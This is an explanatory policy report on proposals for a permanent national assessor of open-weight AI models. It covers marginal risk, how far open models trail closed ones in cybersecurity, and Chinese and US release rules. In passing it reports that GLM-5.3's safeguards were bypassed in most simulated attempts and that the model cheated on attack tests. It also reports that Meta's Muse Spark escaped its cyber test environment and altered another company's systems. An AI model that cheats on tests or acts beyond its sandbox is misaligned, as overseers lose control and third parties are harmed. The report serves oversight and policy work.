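# Proposals for a national body to assess open-source AI risks and unify how models are evaluated

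## Open-weight models and the institutions that test them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so some researchers, officials and legal scholars want a permanent national institution, with its own mandate, staff and budget, to assess the risks these models bring. Industry, safety experts and regulators would take part, and the institution would standardise the tests, which now differ between developers. Most of the proposals would widen the remit of a general AI institute, and few would create a centre for open models alone.

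### What publication allows and what it ends

A model's weights are numbers set during training. Developers show the model a vast number of examples, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The largest published models have a trillion weights or more, and at one byte each, a trillion weights fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Training a model that large takes a data centre and a great deal of money, but the resulting file can be copied in an afternoon.

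The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own machines. Users send requests through a website or from their own software. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described in 2024 what changes when the weights are public. People can run the model on their own computers or on rented ones, so a hospital or a bank need not share its data with the developer. They can also customise the model, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new material. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, and communities can use it to add a language that the original training data neglected. Researchers can also do some kinds of safety research that require the weights.

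*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists what developers can do with a closed model but not with an open one: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find ways around them, choose who has access, and withdraw the model. All of these depend on requests passing through the developer's own machines, where a program can screen them and staff can ban accounts. When the model runs on someone else's hardware, the developer cannot see the requests.

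A model's training to decline harmful requests is one safeguard that does stay with the weights when they are shared. However, anyone who has the weights can often remove this safeguard with further training and distribute the resulting derivative model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the damage.

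Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If a hosting site deletes a model's file, everyone who has downloaded it can still share it. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single host could take it down. NTIA notes, however, that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are easier to enforce than on a laptop. Users can also misuse closed models by tricking them with carefully worded prompts, so open models differ only in degree on misuse, but they are almost impossible to withdraw.

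Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer repair or withdraw the copies others have downloaded, but this release can come some time after the model's launch. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have repaired or withdrawn the model.

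In policy debate, "open-source AI" often means any open-weight model. Strictly, an open-source model comes with its code and information about its training data as well as its weights, so that outsiders can study how the developers made it, and its licence permits nearly any use. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is an example. Meta's Llama models are open-weight only, with licence terms that forbid military use. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes anyway, which suggests that a licence has limited power to prevent misuse once the weights are public. The weights matter most for the risk of misuse, because a person needs nothing else from the developer to repurpose the model.

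### From a test result to a judgment of risk

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. AISI, for instance, has models attack a simulated company network and counts how many of the attack's 32 steps they complete. A risk assessment is a judgment of how likely and how severe harm is, and the step count is only one input to it. The simulated network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms doesn't count against a model. To say whether a published model will lead to more ransomware attacks on small clinics, an assessor has to know who would try, how well clinics defend themselves, how much an attack harms them, and whether the attackers already had something just as good.

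Testers can move from test results to conclusions about harm without noticing. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing and standards centre (since renamed CAISSI), partly guards against this in its report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by presenting its test results separately from its "overall assessment". That assessment is still about the model's ability rather than how much harm would follow from it. In it, the centre judges that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, and significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

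Most participants in the debate agree that the harm to count is the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. As a formula:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The hard part is choosing what to compare an open model with. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) named closed models and older technologies such as search engines. NTIA later added open models already in circulation. The choice of comparison can matter more than any test result, as some invented numbers for break-ins at small clinics show.

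| What attackers can use | Successful break-ins a year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 40 |
| Those, plus closed models | 60 |
| Those, plus open-weight models already published | 90 |
| Those, plus the new open-weight model | 100 |

The marginal risk of the new model is 100 − 90, or 10 break-ins a year. An opponent of the release could get 40 by comparing it with a world that has only closed models, or 60 by comparing it with a world without AI. The figures differ only because the baselines do. NTIA would count a risk as marginal only if it exceeds what closed models, other technology and existing open models already bring, which here leaves the 10. If a rival is going to publish an equally able model three months later anyway, the release adds only three months of harm, or 2.5 break-ins. And if clinics use the new model to find and close holes in their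 own systems, and so prevent 15 break-ins a year, the marginal risk is −5 break-ins a year.

Judging each release only by the risk it adds can hide a large total increase. Ten successive releases that each add 10 break-ins a year add 100 in total, but each assessment shows only a small increase over a baseline that earlier releases have raised. NTIA recognized the problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, but it offered no rule for when the total has grown too large. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, also endorsed marginal risk as the basis for release decisions and left the choice of baseline as a matter for research.

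Researchers cannot observe what would have happened if a model had not been released. They mostly study models that are already public, which can set a baseline but cannot measure what a future model will add. NTIA concluded that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. That would delay action on a closed model, but with an open model it would be too late to act on the model itself.

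### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline for judging the risk that open models add depends largely on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. If they lag far behind, their abilities have long been available through closed services, though with safeguards. If they lag by only weeks, the public gets new abilities without those safeguards almost as soon as the abilities exist.

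Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The paper takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale of general ability, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The highest closed-model score by then was 368. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and such a gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

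Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compared the two for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, while the leading closed models had reached 171. OpenAI's closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

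Timing explains part of the difference between three months and six or seven. Epoch AI published its result on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released to the public or its weights were published. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, whereas Epoch AI includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. This probably explains little of the gap, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available to paying customers, passed 160 in the same month as Mythos Preview.

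The subject of the tests seems to matter more. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated, using its own broader index, that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January, which is shorter than its estimate for cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. Its general score matches that of a closed model from September, while on UK AISI's new simulated networks it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

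Both figures may somewhat understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on public sets but eight to ten months on sets whose questions were secret. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data, by design or by accident. No outside index can include the stronger closed models that developers have not released. The evidence supports little more precision than "a few months", with the gap in cybersecurity towards the longer end.

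### Who tests open models now

Developers are the first to test a model because they have it before anyone else. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 while it finished its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Among public bodies, the US centre publishes assessments of leading Chinese open-weight models, and UK AISI tests open and closed models on the same cybersecurity tasks. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has the legal power to evaluate those models itself. In China, state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory run safety tests on leading models, including Chinese open-weight ones. Independent researchers do much of the remaining testing. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused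 none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

For example, test results for GLM-5.3 from at least four organisations came out between 17 September and 30 October 2026.

The US centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, tested its safeguards, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Epoch AI gave the model the index score of 160. Later in October, Epoch AI also had it turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The security company Irregular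 tested the model on multi-stage attacks and caught it cheating, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

All of this work is useful, and some of the findings agree. But a bypass rate can't be converted into an index score, or an index score into the price of an attack. An official could not combine the four to work out how many more clinics would suffer a break-in because Z.ai published GLM-5.3. It remains an open question whether one permanent national body should do this work, and what common methods it should use.

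## The case for a permanent public assessor of open models

The argument for a permanent public assessor rests on four claims. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Developers choose their own safety tests, and some publish no results at all. Abilities that first appear in closed models reach open ones within months, so a single review soon goes out of date. Serious testing needs specialists, secure computers and classified knowledge, which take years to bring together. There is good evidence for all four claims, but the first two are mainly reasons for more testing, which a university or a contractor could do. The speed at which abilities spread and the time it takes to build expertise are better reasons for a permanent institution.

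### Irreversible releases and voluntary tests

Released weights can't be recalled, so a test does the most good before release. But any competent laboratory could run that test, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify founding an institution. What happens to models after release is a somewhat better reason. According to the *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published *Beyond the Binary*, thousands of variants without safeguards already circulate freely. People also connect old models to new tools. A review on release day can't cover these developments, so someone has to assess the models again later. Still, a government could pay several research groups to do that instead of employing its own testers.

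Developers' own testing is uneven. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues noted that Mistral offered a framework for moderating what users type in, but no further tests of what its models could do. Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which doesn't commit the company to disclosing one. OpenAI promised to test its first open-weight model since 2019 under its internal rules for dangerous abilities, then delayed the release, citing safety concerns. Because companies are free to decide these things for themselves, one developer can release, with hardly any testing, a model that another would think too dangerous to publish.

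The Trump administration's voluntary programme for reviewing new models seems to exclude open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy argues against this exclusion, citing Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting a model from testing because its developer intends to publish its weights. He wants Congress to create a permanent, mandatory review programme that specifically includes open models.

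All this is a strong argument for assessors who don't work for the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more generally that society needs risk assessments from people without commercial or contractual ties to AI companies. A public institute would meet that condition, but so could a private evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid.

### How long a review stays current

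The best evidence on how fast abilities spread comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026 AISI published its first public analysis of how far the leading open-weight models trail closed ones. The analysis included 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

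AISI also tested the models on its 32-step simulated company network, which has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model usually had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | 70 short tasks | 32-step network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
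| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek's weaker model for the price of one with Opus.

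AISI acknowledges that the study has limits. The testers made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability (known as elicitation), so the results probably understate it slightly. AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats them as weaker evidence. When a model stalls at step 11, AISI can't tell from the step count whether the model lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The results also don't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

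AISI also cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. About two months later, in September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete working attacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. A joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes this finding and concludes that Chinese models no longer stay a safe six months behind in cybersecurity. The report's own example is a gap of five months, and Epoch AI's index put the same model six to seven months behind, so less has changed than the report's wording suggests. Even so, an official who relied on AISI's July study in October would have had the wrong model ranked first.

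A review of open models stays current for a few months, so the same tests need to be repeated regularly. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare new models with older ones. If governments convened a new task force with new tests each time, nobody could tell whether the gap had narrowed or the questions had become easier. This is an argument for a permanent assessor, but not for a public one, since a private group such as Epoch AI can also repeat its tests.

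### NTIA's plan to watch the gap

NTIA had asked for this kind of measurement two years earlier. In July 2024 it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It therefore proposed a continuing programme to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the result (NTIA, 2024).

To collect evidence, officials would keep a portfolio of possible dangers, including unlikely ones. NTIA's *Recommendations* call for each entry to include one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. A leading indicator gives advance notice of what open models will be able to do. Closed models are the obvious source of such notice, so NTIA wanted independent or government audits of closed models that were ahead of the open ones.

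Ransomware is one possible example, though not one that NTIA gives. The indicator might be the number of attack steps that the best closed model completes on AISI's simulated network, and the threshold might be completing the whole attack. Once a closed model crossed that threshold, the government would pay for clinics to repair their systems before an open model could also complete the attack.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. On AISI's figures, the runway in cybersecurity was four to seven months in mid-2026. Officials would also have to keep revising their definition of the models that deserve attention. The executive order that commissioned NTIA's report referred to models with "tens of billions of parameters", or weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with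 8 billion, fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on a number of tests. Definitions like this become outdated about as fast as test results do, which is a good reason to put permanent staff in charge of them. NTIA wanted those staff to include lawyers and social scientists as well as technical specialists.

When an indicator crossed its threshold, the government could restrict access to a class of models, for instance by letting people use them only through a hosted service. It could also leave the models unrestricted and reduce the risk in other ways, such as controlling the materials needed for a biological weapon. NTIA thought that restricting model weights would require significant evidence, and it did not settle which legal powers the government could use to do so.

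This is the most detailed American plan specifically for open models, but NTIA described a programme rather than an institution. It gave most of the tasks to "the federal government" at large and expected what was then the US AI Safety Institute to test models. The plan also had little to protect it, and President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, six months after the report came out. The institute continued under new names and later tested Chinese open-weight models, but the government does not appear to have built the portfolio of indicators and thresholds.

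### CAISI+ and the years it takes to build an assessor

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, sets out the fullest plan for a permanent body in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo with figures from mid-2025. It proposes expanding the US centre into a much larger "CAISI+" that would stay inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI+ would cover the catastrophic risks of advanced AI in general, with no separate branch for open models.

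CAISI+ would test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, research how to make AI reliable, and give the president rapid assessments in an emergency. By law, its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. CAISI+ would have no power over developers at first. The federation suggests that the White House study whether the body needs subpoena power or a right of access to models, and then ask Congress for any powers it needs but lacks.

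The federation puts the cost at $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with the $10 million a year that the US centre had. The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing site, cut off from outside networks and protected against theft by foreign states. The site could be small, as the federation cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. But construction would not start for at least a year, and the body would reach full capacity after at least 18 months.

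These dates are a strong reason to found the assessor early. Open models catch up with closed ones after four to seven months, while an assessor takes at least 18 months to become fully operational. If a government founded its assessor only after a closed model showed a dangerous ability, anyone could download an open model with the same ability for at least 11 to 14 months before the assessor was fully working.

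How far this holds for open models depends on which parts of CAISI+ are needed to assess them. The federation wants a secure site largely because some tests require a model's full weights, and a government computer holding them would be a target for thieves. Thieves have no reason to steal weights that a developer has already published, so an assessor could run most tests of published models on ordinary rented machines. It would still need the secure site for secret test material, such as questions about nuclear weapons design, and for models that developers hand over before release.

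Good staff take time to assemble, whichever models they will assess. The Federation of American Scientists wants special hiring rules and higher pay for CAISI+. Another of its proposals, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, suggests a federally funded research centre, which could recruit from the same pool as industry and stay independent of commercial interests. The best argument for a public body is the need for classified knowledge. To judge whether a model would help a terrorist group, a tester has to know what the group is trying to do and where it is stuck, and intelligence agencies don't share that widely.

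Even the federation would require CAISI+ to prove itself before its core functions became permanent. Congress would authorise it for five years, the Government Accountability Office would review it after three, and the National Academies would examine the rigour of its science.

Others want a statute sooner. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urges Congress to authorise the agency permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also asks for a permanent centre, with access to classified computers, and would give it new duties only as it gained the staff and equipment for them. Eventually the most capable models would have to be evaluated before public release. If the centre missed its deadline, developers could release their models without penalty, so a late evaluation of an open model could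 come after its weights were public.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the US centre into law and give it $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This funding is less than a third of the lowest running cost in the CAISI+ plan. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

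Events at the centre this year show why its supporters want it backed by law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the centre still had no permanent head in November. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to the same report, although its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out that autumn. A statute could secure the centre's existence and perhaps its budget, but it would not fill the director's post, and the centre would not have to publish its findings unless Congress wrote that duty into the law.

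Another American proposal would create no new body but would still need a standing team. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The assessment would cover weaknesses such as how easily users can get past a model's safeguards. The department could not recruit testers and write tests in three days, so it would need both in place beforehand. Because the assessment would come after the release, its main use with an open model would be to warn users and defenders.

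### Giving the work to institutes that already exist

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues want existing AI safety institutes, such as AISI, to set risk thresholds and document the test methods. They do not ask for a new body. Developers would open a model only as far as they had shown to be safe. Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal certification through ISO, the international standards organisation, but think it moves too slowly for AI.

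One method Özcan and colleagues recommend is the safety case, a structured argument that AISI has been developing. It starts with a precise claim, such as that a model gives no significant help to someone building a chemical weapon, then sets out the evidence and explains how it supports the claim. The EU AI Office's network of evaluators could also work out methods for open models. Otherwise, they fear, closed models would face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open models received very little.

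Özcan and colleagues would pair each institute with its country's intelligence and biosecurity agencies to bring in classified knowledge. The agencies would help design the tests, and the institute would turn the sensitive findings into guidance it could share abroad without exposing weaknesses. This is much cheaper than building a CAISI+, but it depends on institutes with quite different priorities. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that Singapore's institute concentrates on applications of AI and that the American institute's future was uncertain.

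A workshop in Beijing on 10–11 December 2024 extended the idea beyond national institutes. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University hosted it, and the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, ran the discussion. *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (Castro, 2024) explains that open models suit such an effort because they are already public, so rival countries can work on their safety together. Laboratories in Beijing and Washington can get the same file without asking a company for access.

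The Center for Data Innovation published the resulting statement, which is explicitly about open-source AI. The statement calls for an "enduring, inclusive" safety process that no single country owns, common rules for reporting incidents, and tests that even countries on bad terms could trust. It also recommends research on the marginal risk of open models. But it names no host, budget or powers, and does not specify whether safety institutes or standards organisations should set the standards. It is also hard to judge how much weight to give the statement, because the workshop's rules kept the participants anonymous and some of them may disagree with parts of the text.

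In September 2025, two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Alibaba, Huawei, universities and government-linked laboratories contributed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework's drafters worry that a flaw in one open model will spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train malicious models. They briefly recommend that assessors look harder at how such flaws spread.

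The drafters also recommend "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer mention no single institution that would run it, and they think China's policy community favours "a rich ecosystem of technical standards and model evaluations". The framework is not binding, but it could have effects quickly, since ten days after its release the standards body behind it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. China also has a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, CnAISDA, which likewise has a general remit. Its founders seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

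### Why nobody seems to propose a centre for open models alone

Nobody writing in English or Chinese seems to have proposed a national centre that would assess only open-source AI, though proposals may exist in Korean or Japanese. The free-market R Street Institute comes fairly close. According to its *R Street suggests path for ‘navigating’ open-source AI debate*, analyst Haiman Wong recommends federal guidelines for deploying open-source models, partnerships between government and companies to develop ways of validating them, and some protection from liability, depending on the risk, but she does not ask for a centre. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced a testing centre in March 2026, but that centre covers data and AI security in general.

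NTIA's reasoning suggests that the best warning of what open models will do next year is what closed models do now. An assessor confined to open models would miss that warning and learn of each new ability only when the weights were released. A general institute can test the closed model first and have months to prepare before an open one catches up.

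## The case for making publication depend on an assessment

An assessor without legal powers can warn clinics about a dangerous open model, but it can't stop the developer from publishing the weights. Some legislators and legal scholars therefore want a rule that developers may publish the weights of their most capable models only after those models pass an assessment. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows why a warning may not be enough.

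Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China. On 23 July British and American government testers published a joint assessment that found the model's safeguards had not kept it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

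The testers finished four days before Moonshot published the weights, when it could still have kept them private. The British and American governments could not order Moonshot to wait, but the Chinese government could have. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is confident that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

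Governments can still restrict a closed model after its release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Whether or not the order was wise, it worked on models that people were already using. A similar order to Moonshot after 27 July would have left every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 in place. The best argument for giving a government power over release is that, with an open model, this power loses most of its effect after publication.

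Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that a power over release would have changed anything. The joint assessment also rated the attack skills of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, so an assessor who looked only at marginal risk might have approved the release. The power would still have helped the testers, because an assessor whose approval the developer needs can insist on seeing the weights early. Testers who can reach a model only through its developer's service can't find out how it behaves after unrestricted fine-tuning.

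OpenAI's plan for a permanent US centre would make testing mandatory for the most capable models, but a bad result could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in a commentary that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up with new models, and that its consequences would have to come from legal liability for severe harms. Liability is a poor substitute for a veto when the weights are public, because a court can make the developer compensate victims, if it has the money, but can't get the weights back.

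### Tiered release and negative lists in China

The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese rules on publication would affect the risk more than any other country's. Cheung and Wang describe several proposals. At a May 2026 roundtable on open-source AI held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting the technology into three tiers. Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would fall under export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed or open only in a limited way under strict control.

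The export controls in the middle tier would probably, in effect, restrict publication. Anyone abroad can download a file from a public website, so a developer would presumably need a licence before uploading a model's weights.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants the government to draw up a negative list, which names what developers may not publish. The list would bar a model if someone could use its weights to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion would bar almost every good coding model, because programmers look for flaws in software every day, and it would certainly have barred GLM-5.3. To be usable, the list would have to specify how much more a model may help than existing tools do, and which tools to compare it with.

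None of this is law. A major project of China's National Social Science Fund supported Huang's research, but that doesn't make its recommendations government policy. Cheung and Wang write in their summary that Beijing is "converging on" tiered governance, which overstates their evidence. They cite legal scholars, meetings at the Ministry of Commerce, and a commentary account run by the state broadcaster that explained the idea to a general audience in late July. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that the system "remains a conversation".

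The ministry's meetings come closest to policy. Officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to a Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang, the officials also suggested using the National Security Law to punish people who leak or steal AI technology. An assessment with the same purpose, protecting Chinese technology from foreigners, would examine whether a release gives away an advantage. It might not cover whether the release helps criminals break into a clinic.

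China also has good reasons to keep publishing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country has 5% of America's computing power. Open weights partly make up for this shortage, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them. The Chinese government, banks and army can also run the models offline on classified data. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for open source and, shortly afterwards, for "security and controllability", which Webster reads as a tension Beijing has yet to resolve.

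Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only if risks they can't reduce in other ways outweigh these benefits. Proof that a model can help someone create a new pathogen might persuade them, though they could also respond by making developers keep dangerous information out of the training data. They may also think they have time, since American models are roughly six months ahead. American developers should therefore run into new dangers first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This resembles NTIA's idea of watching closed models for advance notice. It depends on American companies publicly reporting what went wrong, and on the danger becoming apparent within those six months.

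### Three bills in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current American bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Each would create a new regulator for advanced AI in general within the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test | What release would depend on |
|---|---|---|
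| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval in advance |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Meeting government safety standards, with the Commerce Secretary able to block release |

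Hashim and colleagues mention no special rule for open weights in any of the bills, so the effect on open models depends on how each bill's general rules apply.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to making publication depend on an assessment. A licence for each release would presumably cover the release of weights. But Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as services and published their weights 11 or 12 days later. If approval of the service also covered the weights, a developer could get a licence for a model with safeguards and then publish the weights, which would let anyone remove those safeguards.

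The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte proposed on 23 July, addresses this problem directly (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which is a change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report with its risk assessments. However, the report could come out "before or when" the developer deploys the model (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), so a company could comply by publishing the report and the weights at the same time.

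The July version also let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order suspending a model's release for 45 days, after a preliminary finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Moonshot's 11 days would have left enough time for such an order, but the standard is high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Fifty separate ransomware attacks on small clinics would probably not count. The order would restrict only the developer, so it would have little effect on weights that other people already had.

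Most open-weight developers would be exempt from the strictest part of that version. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation. Meta would almost certainly meet both thresholds, but a start-up could publish an equally capable model without hiring one.

The SAFE AI Act's timing suits open models better, because its evaluators would test models before any deployment, even inside the company. Its sponsors also want an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. That announcement doesn't mention open weights either. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other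 measures would take effect after 18 months. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will have matched today's best closed models, and probably several later ones, before the evaluators start work.

The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It's unclear how this would apply to a model that a stranger has fine-tuned and runs at home. If the developer stayed liable, few companies would publish weights.

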